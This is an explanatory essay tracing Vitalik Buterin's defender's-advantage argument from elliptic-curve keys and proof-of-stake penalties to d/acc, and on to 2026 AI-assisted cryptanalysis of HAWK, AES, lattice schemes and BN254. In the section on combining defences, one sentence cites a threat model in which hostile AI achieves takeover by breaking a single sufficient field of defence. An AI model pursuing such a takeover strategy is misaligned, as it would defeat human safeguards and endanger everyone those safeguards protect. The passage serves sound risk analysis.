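# Vitalik Buterin on the defender's advantage: from cryptography to defensive acceleration

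## What Buterin argued in 2016 and the cryptography behind it

A system has a defender's advantage when attacking it takes far more resources than building, using and protecting it. The comparison between the two is called the offence-defence balance, and it differs between fields. Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-Canadian programmer, proposed the Ethereum blockchain in 2013, at nineteen. At the end of 2016 he argued that cryptography is one of the very few fields where the balance still heavily favours the defender, and that people who design new digital systems should preserve that advantage. He made the claim in one paragraph of a short essay, "A Proof-of-Stake Design Philosophy", which is mostly about the narrower question of how a blockchain can make its attackers pay. Buterin reprinted the essay in *Proof of Stake*, a 2022 collection of his writing, under the date 30 December 2016.

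The essay draws on the cypherpunks, a movement that Eric Hughes, Tim May and John Gilmore started in the early 1990s to promote strong cryptography as a protection for privacy and individual freedom. Anderson (2020) explains in *Privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful* that the cypherpunks also saw cryptography as the best means of resisting authoritarian governments. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively to the world. He added that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system, a claim about durability that does not address the cost of an attack.

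WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange (2012) made this comparison in print before Buterin, writing in *Cypherpunks*, "It is easier to encrypt information than it is to decrypt it." He added that an individual can encrypt something so well that the strongest superpower, with all its resources, may not be able to read it. Buterin's argument is recognisably the same, including the lone person holding off a state, but he added a contrast with other fields and, more importantly, a rule for engineers.

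### From castles to a design rule

Buterin argued that castles are far easier to destroy than to build, and that islands are defensible but can still be attacked. An ordinary person's elliptic-curve keys, by contrast, are secure enough to hold out against a state. (An elliptic-curve key is a secret number that lets its holder sign messages or payments. It has a matching public key, from which it should be infeasible to compute the secret.) On Buterin's reading, the cypherpunks set out to use this asymmetry to build a world that better preserves individual autonomy. Cryptoeconomics, the design of systems that combine cryptography with financial incentives, extends that project from protecting private messages to trying to protect whole systems through which people coordinate. He concluded that anyone who claims the cypherpunk inheritance should build systems that are "much more expensive to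 destroy or disrupt than they are to use and maintain".

Buterin also wrote that making systems easier to defend than to attack is "simply sound engineering". Someone with no interest in cypherpunk politics can accept that argument, since they may still want a payment network that is expensive to wreck.

In a February 2017 essay on decentralization in the same collection, Buterin put rough numbers on the castle side of the comparison. A building that costs $10 million to put up may cost less than $100,000 to destroy, and one that costs $1 million perhaps $30,000. The attacker's advantage is smaller for the cheaper building, about thirtyfold instead of more than a hundredfold, but the attacker is ahead in both cases.

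The argument is weakest where it moves from keys to systems of coordination. Mathematics makes a key hard to break, but a blockchain consists of people with money and computers, and somebody has to write rules that make attacking it cost more than running it.

### Why a key costs little to use and a great deal to break

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. All users of a given curve share a starting point, G. Each user picks a secret whole number k, up to about 2^256, and publishes the point Q = kG, which is k copies of G added together.

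The holder's computer avoids most of those additions by doubling G to get 2G, doubling that to get 4G, and so on, then adding the results that correspond to the 1s in k's binary form. For a 256-bit number, this takes about 255 doublings and an average of 128 additions, or fewer than 400 operations. Signing a payment involves one calculation of this kind and takes a fraction of a second.

The attacker knows G and Q and wants k. The best general method for an ordinary computer is to compute points of the form aG + bQ, keeping track of a and b, until two different pairs of values give the same point. If aG + bQ = a'G + b'Q, then k equals (a − a') divided by (b' − b), in arithmetic modulo the number of points. The birthday paradox implies that finding such a collision takes roughly the square root of the number of points. For a curve with about 2^256 points, that is about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38,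 steps.

Suppose the attacker manages 10^21 steps a second. This is a generous assumption, about 600 times the rate that *Proof of Stake FAQs*, a page on Ethereum's wiki that cites the 2016 essay, gave for the entire Bitcoin network at the time, and Bitcoin's puzzles are much simpler to compute. The search would still take 3.4 × 10^17 seconds, or about 11 billion years, not far short of the age of the universe. The attacker needs nearly 10^36 times as many steps as the owner's 400 operations.

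Longer keys widen the gap between the owner's work and the attacker's. Two extra bits double the attacker's work. Going from 256 bits to 512 multiplies the attacker's work by 3.4 × 10^38 but the owner's by only about eight, because the owner's computer does twice as many operations and each multiplication, on numbers twice as long, takes about four times as much computation. A castle wall twice as thick takes about twice the stone to build, but it doesn't make the besieger's task astronomically harder.

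All of this rests on the assumption that no shortcut exploits the structure of the particular curve. Mathematicians have proved that an attacker who uses only the curve's addition rule cannot do much better than the square root, but they have not ruled out such a shortcut. Confidence that none exists comes from decades of failed attempts to find one. Assange called encryption an embodiment of the laws of physics and wrote that following the cypherpunks behind it would take infinite resources. This overstates the case, because the resources needed are finite and nobody has proved that they must be so large. The figure of 2^128 also applies only to an attacker who uses a conventional computer and calculates the key instead of stealing it. A large quantum computer would need far fewer steps.

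### From keys to blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep without a central administrator. An attacker may try to rewrite it, for instance to take back a payment after receiving the goods. In proof of work, which Bitcoin uses and Ethereum used until September 2022, participants called miners use computing power to add blocks of transactions and receive new coins in return. In a 51% attack, a miner with more than half of the computing power can add blocks faster than all the others combined and replace recent blocks.

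Buterin objected that under proof of work, defence costs as much as attack. To discourage attackers with a budget smaller than x, the network has to spend x, and keep spending it every day. He also objected that mining "kills trees". Ethereum (2014) had published an early form of the cost argument on its blog, estimating that a 51% attack would cost about as much as two hours of the network's computing, given a liquid market in computing power.

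Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) calculate the cost of an attack in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*. If miners together earn d in each time slot, competition from new entrants pushes their total spending up to about d. An attacker who needs A times the existing resources, with A below 2, and holds them for T slots pays A × d × T, which is less than 2dT. The cost therefore depends on the network's running costs over a few hours and hardly at all on the value of its machines. The same formula applies to staked coins if nobody confiscates them, which complicates Buterin's argument. Locking up coins instead of burning electricity does not help by itself, so any advantage has to come from confiscating an attacker's coins.

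Proof of work can also punish an attacker. Bitcoin's miners use chips that can only solve its proof-of-work puzzle, so users could respond to an attack by changing the puzzle, which would make the attacker's chips worthless. Buterin granted this but thought it would work only once, after which the attacker could attack repeatedly. Changing the puzzle would also ruin every honest miner, a consequence that Budish and colleagues call "scorched earth".

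Proof of stake replaces the machines with deposits. Participants called validators lock up money, vote on blocks, earn a modest reward, and lose the deposit if they provably break the rules. Buterin's slogan was "security comes from putting up economic value-at-loss". The essay defines a block as having x-dollar security if one can prove that no conflicting block can become equally final unless the validators who helped the switch pay x dollars in penalties.

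*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) showed how to get such a proof. In its scheme, a block becomes final only when validators holding at least two-thirds of all deposits vote for it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, the two groups of voters must share validators who hold at least a third of all deposits, since 2/3 + 2/3 exceeds the whole by 1/3. Those validators have signed contradictory votes. Anyone can submit the pair of signatures as evidence and collect a small finder's fee, and the software then takes the culprits' entire deposits. A second rule, against overlapping votes, extends the proof to votes at different heights in the chain. Validators who leave wait about four months for their money, so that evidence has time to surface.

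Buterin describes penalties "hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rewards" that validators earned in the meantime. The ratio depends on how long that period is. If deposits earn 5% a year, a lost deposit equals twenty years of rewards, which is about a thousand times the rewards of one week, a hundred times those of ten weeks, and only twenty times those of a year. The asymmetry is real but far smaller than the one that protects a cryptographic key.

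Estimates of the gain over proof of work also depend on such choices. The wiki's *Proof of Stake FAQs* give a factor of 27. The calculation starts with $1,000 that earns $50 a year under either system. Chips lose value and need electricity, so a miner can put only $111 of the $1,000 into them, which makes outbuying the miners nine times cheaper. A depositor, who can withdraw after some months, might lock up $3,000 for the same $50, which makes outbuying the depositors three times more expensive. Multiplying nine by three gives 27, but the $3,000 is a guess, so the factor of three has no firm basis.

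*Proof-of-stake vs proof-of-work*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, gives a factor of about 20 for the graphics cards that miners mostly used on Ethereum. It also estimates the cost of an attack at about $4.6 billion, which is a third of 14 million staked ether at $1,000 each. The attacker would lose that money and have to raise it again for a second attempt. Both comparisons come from sources affiliated with Ethereum.

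### The $50 million attack

Buterin saw the defender's advantage most clearly in what happens after an attack. A majority of validators could in theory collude and take over a chain. The other users would then agree on a hard fork, a change of software that starts a new version of the ledger, and would delete the colluders' deposits. If the attack cost $50 million, then two days later the chain would be running again, the attackers would have lost that money, and everyone else would probably be a little richer, because fewer coins would remain and each should be worth more. Buterin wrote that cleaning up would not be much harder than the repair of November 2016, when a bug in one of Ethereum's main programs briefly split the ledger in two.

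The $50 million is an illustration. Near the end of the essay, Buterin asks whether users would rather issue 1% more ether a year and have an attack cost $50 million, or issue none and have it cost $5 million.

The comparison to a bug is flattering, since nobody gains by keeping a bug. A closer precedent came five months earlier, in June 2016, when a hacker exploited a glitch in The DAO, an investment fund built out of software on Ethereum. The fund had raised $150 million and held about 15% of all ether. Buterin campaigned for a hard fork to erase the theft, and most of the community went along, amid fierce debate over whether the code should stand as written. Nathan Schneider, the editor of *Proof of Stake*, judges that the community's trust in Buterin was decisive. The community recovered, but it relied on one man's standing, which is awkward for a decentralized system.

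Buterin acknowledges this dependence in his essay. He argues that people are good at reaching agreement over weeks and months, and that an attacker who rewrote a month of history would also have to fool the *New York Times*, the web archives and every trusted member of the community, which is about as hard as persuading the world that the moon landings never happened. This argument is convincing for disputes over which version of the ledger came first, but weaker for disputes over who is guilty. A validator who signs two contradictory votes leaves evidence, but one who refuses to include certain payments does not, because, as the *Proof of Stake FAQs* explain, the ledger looks the same whether validators blocked a payment, the fee was too low, or nobody sent it. People then have to use their own judgement to decide whom to punish.

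*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* calls such a recovery "a substantial governance challenge". Exchanges will have paid out money against transactions that the fork undoes, and some users will have profited from the dishonest chain and will fight to keep it. An attacker can also target people directly with misinformation, intimidation of developers or bribes, often with very little capital. The $50 million figure includes none of this, only the penalty. If a cheap campaign can stop the community from agreeing, the attacker may have the advantage at the social layer.

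According to the wiki, an attack this expensive will almost never happen, so the community will almost never have to coordinate, and proof of work needs the same last resort. Both points are fair, but the first assumes that the automatic penalty works, which researchers have since tested.

### When penalties can be made to work

Budish and colleagues asked under what conditions a protocol can make an attack expensive for the attacker without harming honest participants. They proved two impossibility results and one positive result.

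Punishment of this kind is impossible when honest participants may come and go freely and the attacker controls at least half of the resources, even on a reliable network. If half the participants secretly build their own version of the ledger, as though they had never heard from the others, and publish it later, a newcomer cannot tell which half was dishonest. Any rule that punishes the dishonest half would therefore punish the honest half if the roles were reversed. This result applies to Bitcoin and every similar design, and it supports Buterin's complaint about proof of work more firmly than the one-to-one ratio did.

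It is also impossible when messages can be delayed without limit and the attacker holds at least a third of the stake. The attacker shows two groups different histories and sells its stake before the groups can compare them.

Targeted punishment is possible when all honest stakeholders stay active, message delays have a known limit, and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake. Budish and colleagues built a protocol that achieves it by adding a third round of voting to a standard two-round design, so that proof of guilt reaches honest participants before the culprits can cash out. The limit on delays can be days or weeks, long enough for people to telephone one another. Designers can raise the two-thirds bound by requiring larger majorities, but this makes the chain easier to stall. A chain built to punish attackers with up to 80% of the stake can guarantee progress only while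 less than 20% of the stake is working against it.

Ethereum's protocol is similar to this one but not identical. The theorems help make sense of its slow withdrawals and its gradual reduction of absent validators' deposits, which both help enforce the conditions under which penalties can be effective. Buterin's example therefore holds up well for an attacker with between one-third and two-thirds of the stake. But his phrase, "majority collusion", also covers attackers with more than two-thirds.

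Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, examined what a larger coalition could do. A penalty takes effect only when validators include it in a final block, so a coalition that controls which blocks become final can leave it out. The paper describes how such a coalition could form without anyone having to sign incriminating votes to find accomplices, which is the reason usually given for why it never would. Validators register their willingness to attack through a public program on the blockchain, which requires no contradictory signatures. If too few sign up by the deadline, the program cancels the attack and nobody has broken a rule. If enough do, they attack, block all evidence against themselves, and withdraw their deposits in full. Chung and Liu-Zhang proved that for profit-seeking validators this is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them gains by deviating alone, however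 small the profit and however large the deposits.

The model is idealised: it ignores the probable fall in the coin's price, and the coalition needs more power than it takes to produce two conflicting histories. In a design like Casper, that means about two-thirds of the stake, the point at which the guarantee of Budish and colleagues no longer holds. But the model does weaken the idea that security grows in proportion to the money at stake. An ordinary lender can rely on a court that the borrower does not control. Budish draws a similar contrast in the expanded version of a paper that first circulated in 2018. He argues that trust based on law gets cheaper with scale, because society pays once for a credible deterrent and spreads the cost over a great deal of business. Chung and Liu-Zhang conclude that the only effective recourse against a coalition this large may be punishment from outside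 the protocol, by a court or by a community that agrees to fork. Their result therefore doesn't rule out Buterin's hard fork, but the community could not rely on the automatic penalty that was supposed to make a fork unnecessary.

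## How the argument grew into defensive acceleration

In 2016 Buterin treated cryptography as a rare exception in a world where attack is usually easier than defence. Seven years later he proposed making defence easier in every field, from medicine to public debate, by speeding up technologies that make people harder to attack. He called the programme d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

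### Smaller targets

Buterin's example of the two buildings comes from *The Meaning of Decentralization*, which he published in February 2017, five weeks after the proof-of-stake essay. He used it to illustrate that the modern world often favours the attacker, but added that this advantage is smaller against smaller targets. Destroying one $10 million building would cost an attacker $100,000, while destroying ten $1 million buildings would cost $300,000.

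Splitting up a target narrows the gap, but the attacker is still far ahead. On these figures, which are only illustrative, the cost of destroying a building grows roughly with the square root of its value. If that held at every size, destroying a building would cost as much as it is worth only at a value of about $640. A cryptographic key, by contrast, gives the defender the advantage.

Buterin applied the same reasoning to people. If validators stand to lose $50 million for attacking a blockchain, the chain is equally secure in a simple economic model whether one company or a hundred put up the money. But a person facing a death threat will stop caring about $50 million. If ten people hold the deposits, the attacker has to threaten all ten at once.

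The benefit depends on the attacker having to spend effort on each target separately. Buterin made this point too, noting that four jet engines are safer than one unless they all have the same fault from the same factory. Software is especially prone to this problem because an attacker who finds a bug in one copy of a program can use it against every other copy with almost no extra effort.

### Why easy defence might support free government

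Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen released a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but doubted that the profit motive would lead to the right technologies. He argued that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and that solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate support.

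The idea of choosing which technologies to speed up predates d/acc. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, call it differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. Buterin acknowledged this influence and described d/acc as a rebranding of the idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

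Buterin's argument for that emphasis starts with geography. A loosely governed community can survive without a strong ruler where defence is easy, but where it is hard, people tend to end up under whoever wins the fighting. Switzerland leaves much of its power to the cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and Buterin attributes its survival partly to skilful politics and partly to its mountains. Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, sheltered societies that lived without a state. The Eurasian steppes offered no such shelter, and in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the mentality there as conquer or be conquered.

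These are a few chosen cases, and some of them also count against the argument. In the interview Buterin named the British Empire as an example of how the safety of an island encourages trade and openness, but the same safety left Britain free to conquer other people. Similarly, castle walls that protected a lord from his king also protected him from his peasants. Buterin allowed for this in his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), writing that he wanted defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". It therefore matters who can afford the defence, and cryptographic keys do well by that standard because anyone can make one for free.

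Buterin's other argument, which relies less on history, is that better defences reduce the need for punishment. A secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and fast vaccines reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease. He thinks groups without a central authority are bad at punishing people, and that this is why even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a board. He came to this view through advising Gitcoin, a platform where small donors influence how a shared fund is divided among public projects. After some Twitter influencers collected large sums, he proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's share, but many users hated the idea.

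### The four fields

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical and informational, and divides each of those in two. Large-scale physical defence includes weapons such as missile interceptors, but he is wary of them. He told 80,000 Hours that a person might start building weapons to help Ukraine and find a year later that most people's attention is on the war in Gaza. He prefers sturdier infrastructure, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. Solar power in every village and local food production would help people survive without those supply chains, and he sees little risk of anyone using them to attack.

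Small-scale physical defence is biological and includes air filters, ultraviolet disinfection, tests of wastewater for new pathogens, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from open instructions. Buterin wants people around the world to have a vaccine or other protection within a month of an outbreak. In the interview he imagined a plague in which each patient infects eighteen others, and estimated that clean indoor air might cut that to nine or fewer. At nine, the disease would still spread rapidly, and vaccines, masks and isolation would have to prevent at least eight of every nine remaining infections to stop it.

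In the world of information, Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Nobody disputes that a thief who breaks into a digital wallet is in the wrong, so engineers can protect wallets without settling any argument about values. With misinformation, people disagree about what is false, and scams fall somewhere between these two cases.

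For the disputed cases, Buterin wants tools that do not appoint an official judge of truth. His favourite is Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) that lets users write corrections to posts and vote on one another's corrections. The software estimates how much each vote reflects the voter's political leaning and how much it reflects the note's quality, then displays notes that win support across the political spectrum. Buterin recalled a successful note on a post by the novelist Stephen King, who had presented a monthly count of Covid deaths as a daily one. Such a system works best when there is a plain fact to check. He conceded that critics find Community Notes insufficient, and that calling some of these tools "defence" is a stretch.

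Ethereum's penalties also involve both cyber defence and information defence. Catching a validator who signs contradictory votes is cyber defence, while deciding whether a validator is deliberately blocking payments is information defence, which is harder.

### Blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs

Buterin places his own field under cyber defence. A blockchain lets people share records and money without relying on a company that can change the rules. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, a government signs the data in a passport, so the holder's phone can prove that it has a validly signed passport from that country without revealing whose it is.

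The same calculation can give the holder a code that stays the same on every visit to a website but does not reveal their name. The website can then limit each person to one account and ban those who misbehave. A spammer who wants a million accounts would need a million passports. Residents of Zuzalu, a two-month gathering in Montenegro in 2023, used a similar system called Zupass, which let them vote anonymously but only once in each poll.

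This is close to the cost gap that Buterin asked for in 2016, though much smaller than the one that protects a key. A government can print as many passports as it likes. People can also sell their identities. Buterin imagined a buyer going to a village in Ghana and paying $35 for each identity issued by Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to verify that each person is unique. At that price, a million identities would cost $35 million, which would deter most spammers but perhaps not a state.

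### What carried over from 2016

The texts only partly support reading d/acc as the 2016 argument applied to everything. *My techno-optimism* does not mention the cypherpunks or repeat the claim that cryptography is one of the few fields that favour the defender. Buterin also stopped comparing the cost of destroying a system with the cost of using and maintaining it, as he had in 2016. In 2023 he asked more loosely whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them.

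He came closest to the old claim when he wrote that anyone who can hack into users' wallets can anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has stayed put for over a decade. That is good evidence that careful owners can protect a key, since few targets offer a thief so much. But he also called computer security in general "pretty terrible" and said that far more cryptocurrency gets lost or stolen than he would like.

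A month later, Buterin returned to the cypherpunks in *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* (2023), which listed seven values for the Ethereum community, among them decentralization, resistance to censorship and openness to all. The list does not include a high cost of attack, but he did explain how methods from cryptocurrency might reach other fields. Thieves constantly attack cryptocurrency users, and the sums are too large to ignore. Because the community also refuses to rely on a company or government for its safety, it has to find open defences, which others can copy once they mature. As a precedent, he noted that the makers of the encryption program PGP tried for decades to get ordinary people to use cryptographic keys and largely failed, and that cryptocurrency then gave millions of people a reason to have one.

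In the same essay, Buterin blamed high transaction fees for letting gamblers take over Ethereum. Fees had at times passed $100, which few people would pay for anything except speculation. This also matters to the 2016 rule, because a system can lose its advantage by becoming either cheap to attack or expensive to use.

In 2025 Buterin described d/acc as an extension of cryptocurrency's values to other technologies. He listed those values as decentralization, resistance to censorship, and an open global economy and society. He therefore claims himself that the values carried over. It is a reasonable interpretation that the cost argument did too, since in the same essay he asked for tools better suited to building and protecting than to destruction, which is nearly the design rule of 2016.

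### Defensive, decentralized and accelerating

Buterin explained in the 2025 essay why he would not drop any part of the name. Some people want decentralized technology but don't care whether it helps defence. He replied that when attack is easy, the world remains at constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently.

Buterin disagrees with those who would accept central control for the sake of safety, because he thinks the danger often comes from central authorities. He gives two examples from Covid. Governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. Scientists still dispute the first example, so the second is better, although it shows a central body failing to protect people rather than attacking them.

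Buterin argued that slowing technology down does harm and lets whoever cheats get ahead. He granted that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far, but thought such restraint could not last forever. This argument is also a problem for d/acc, because if cheats will always pursue forbidden technologies, some will pursue offensive ones. Defenders would then have to make progress faster than the cheats, as well as choosing to work on defense.

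In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen liked Buterin's essay but questioned how much power decentralized tools spread. He observed that technology gives control to the people who make the tools. Anyone may modify an open-source browser, for example, but hardly anyone has the skill and time. Similarly, most users of zero-knowledge proofs will have to trust the few people who can check them.

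### Technologies that serve both sides

Nielsen also doubted that people could sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive. A technology isn't necessarily offensive because its owners can use it to kill, since a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, and vaccines aren't weapons.

Buterin had anticipated the objection in *My techno-optimism*. He wrote that people argue about whether a tax reduces or increases freedom without concluding that freedom is a useless idea, and that unclear cases at the edges are a reason to understand a principle better. This is a fair answer for clear cases such as air filters and nerve gas, but it is less convincing when the unclear cases are central, as cryptography is. Encryption favours whoever holds the key, and in a ransomware attack that is the attacker, who encrypts the victim's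 files and demands payment for a key the victim has no hope of working out.

A loose definition also makes it easy for people to relabel what they were already doing. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, the result is often a 10% change in behaviour and 90% new descriptions of existing work. The risk has grown as the term has spread. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a critical post on an effective altruism forum, treats Buterin's programme as the standard version of the idea and notes that OpenAI describes its Rosalind Biodefense project as a way to advance defensive acceleration in biology.

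### Who pays

Defence is often a public good. It benefits people who did not pay for it, so private buyers buy too little of it. A café that filters its air protects everyone its customers would otherwise have infected, but it cannot charge those people. Nielsen complained that Buterin never specified how the market should change to correct this. He wrote that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that in the long run the world would have been better off if they had made ten times the profit.

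One of the two main criticisms Buterin had heard concerned funding; the other was that AI may arrive too soon for any of this to matter. Part of his answer on funding is that some of the work is cheap. He estimated that many neglected defences against disease would need at most $5 billion of government money. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a programme for defensive companies in 2024, with an option to invest $250,000 in each, but this kind of investment suits only products with paying customers. Buterin's own contribution to biodefence began when he gave away joke cryptocurrency that he thought would fetch at most $25 million, and the recipients sold it for about $470 million.

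In 2025 he offered a more general answer, based on new ways to fund public goods. In quadratic funding, which Gitcoin uses, a project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations would get $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a shared pot, while a project with one $100 donation would get only that $100. The formula rewards broad support, but it also rewards popularity, as Buterin admits, and neglects the obscure software that popular projects depend on.

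His newer scheme, deep funding, is meant to correct this. Jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third. They answer only a small random sample of these questions, and competing AI models estimate the other answers. The models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight.

These methods divide up money that somebody still has to provide. Cryptocurrency investors have funded software they use themselves, but they have much less reason to pay for clean air in schools. Making companies liable for damage, which Buterin also came to favour, would at least give those companies a motive to buy protection. Nielsen's question about how to make safety profitable is still largely unanswered.

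### Strength in one field and weakness in another

In the 2024 interview, Buterin argued that a field that favours attackers need not be fatal, because fields that favour defenders can compensate. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favours the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago. A reader who commented on the published interview could not see how one field could compensate for another, arguing that secure computers do not stop a plague and that nuclear weapons have surely tilted warfare towards attack. The reader is right about nuclear weapons by Buterin's own 2016 measure, which compares the cost of destroying something with the cost of building it. Fear of retaliation has discouraged the use of nuclear weapons, but it does not make a city harder to destroy.

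Strong defences can make up for weak ones when an attacker has to get past all of them. An invader who has to cross mountains, hold territory and feed an army can fail at any stage, but someone who releases a lethal virus needs to succeed only once. Suppose defences in each of the four fields have a 95% chance of holding, independently of one another. An attacker who must break all four succeeds about once in 160,000 attempts, while one who needs to break only one has a 19% chance. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* applies the same reasoning to hostile AI, which could defeat a whole set of defences by winning in any one field that is enough for a takeover.

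Nielsen worried most about an extreme version of this problem. He asked whether there might be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could end civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He thought d/acc was very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he thought it was a good start, but believed the only safe policy would be never to discover them. Defence can still reduce the number of such recipes, because whether a technology is ruinous depends on what people have built to withstand it. For example, a home-made virus is much less dangerous in a world with clean indoor air and a vaccine within a month.

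## Whether keys and software still favour the defender as AI improves

A thief who wants someone's cryptocurrency can calculate the secret key, exploit a mistake in the software that handles it, or trick the owner into approving a payment. Buterin's 2016 claim covers only the first method, which takes about 2^128 steps. AI could make all three easier, but defenders can use the same models to check their own mathematics and code.

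### When a longer key is enough

Some attacks reduce a safety margin without closing the exponential gap between the owner's work and the attacker's. The owner can then restore the margin with a longer key.

This happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, was considering it, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

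HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos found one, which cut the expected work of attacking the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

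The work needed to attack HAWK still grows exponentially, its larger versions remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key length restores the original security. But longer keys remove much of what made HAWK attractive, so a scheme can lose its usefulness even when the gap between the defender's work and the attacker's remains exponential. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

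Ciphers have a similar margin in the number of times they scramble the data. AES-128, a version of the standard cipher, uses ten rounds of scrambling. Mythos made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. The model did far better against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, though its attack covers only 13 of the 24 rounds and leaves a margin of 11. The earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finds the key in under an hour on a desktop computer.

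Longer keys don't restore the defender's advantage when an attack closes the exponential gap. The best-known example is Shor's algorithm, a method for quantum computers that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. The work it needs to find an elliptic-curve key grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length multiplies both the attacker's work and the owner's by about eight. The attack needs a much larger quantum computer than anyone is known to have built. Attacks on ordinary computers can sometimes close the gap too. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, another candidate for a NIST standard, in about an hour on a laptop, without help from AI.

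AI can try many more attacks on a scheme than people can, but checking the results is slower. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it, while experts have to examine the reasoning behind the AES result. Mythos needed a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence in it. This delay hurts defenders more than thieves, because a thief can try an attack and see whether it works.

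### The discoveries of late 2026

At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several schemes meant to replace elliptic curves. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026), three of them support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than that of Shor's algorithm, but more slowly than the exponential time that protects a key.

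A simple formula of this type, though not the one in the paper, is n raised to the power log₂ n, where n is the key length. A key length of 256 gives 2^64 steps and a length of 512 gives 2^81, so doubling the key length multiplies the attacker's work by about 131,000. For an elliptic-curve key attacked with an ordinary computer, the same doubling multiplies the work by 2^128. The owner would still gain from longer keys, but much less. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the lattice standards NIST has adopted, but it expects the attack to improve.

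In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a separate discovery by their researchers, who had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, so the statement does not show whether elliptic-curve keys are affected. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum schemes in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

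Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, judged that existing systems are less secure than people had thought and will stay secure for less time, though he considered "cracked" the wrong word for what had happened. The companies have a good reason to keep their methods secret while others replace vulnerable systems. But secrecy means that outsiders have to trust two companies and the US government about which systems are safe, which is uncomfortable for anyone who took up cryptography to avoid that kind of trust. Replacing a scheme also does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

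### Ethereum's own curves

A day later the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, issued a more specific warning. According to Abrams's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026), the foundation considers a system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash vulnerable to today's computers, but regards ordinary wallets and the Ethereum blockchain as safe. The system uses a curve called BN254. The four affected pools hold about $444 million, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026).

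BN254 supports an operation called a pairing, which combines two of the curve's points into an element of a much larger number system and makes very short zero-knowledge proofs possible. The curve behind ordinary wallets has no usable pairing. The pairing also gives attackers another way to find a secret, because they can move the problem into the larger system, where faster methods exist. After researchers improved those methods in 2016, cryptographers lowered their estimates of BN254's strength from 2^128 steps to roughly 2^100.

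Tornado Cash lets people deposit ether and later withdraw it to a new address by proving that one of the deposits is theirs without revealing which one. These proofs rely on a hard mathematical problem on the elliptic curve BN254, and anyone who could solve it could forge proofs and take other people's deposits. A longer key would fix this in principle, but nobody can change the programs that hold the money, so users would have to withdraw it. Hughes considered it a strength that nobody can destroy software, but here that permanence also prevents a repair.

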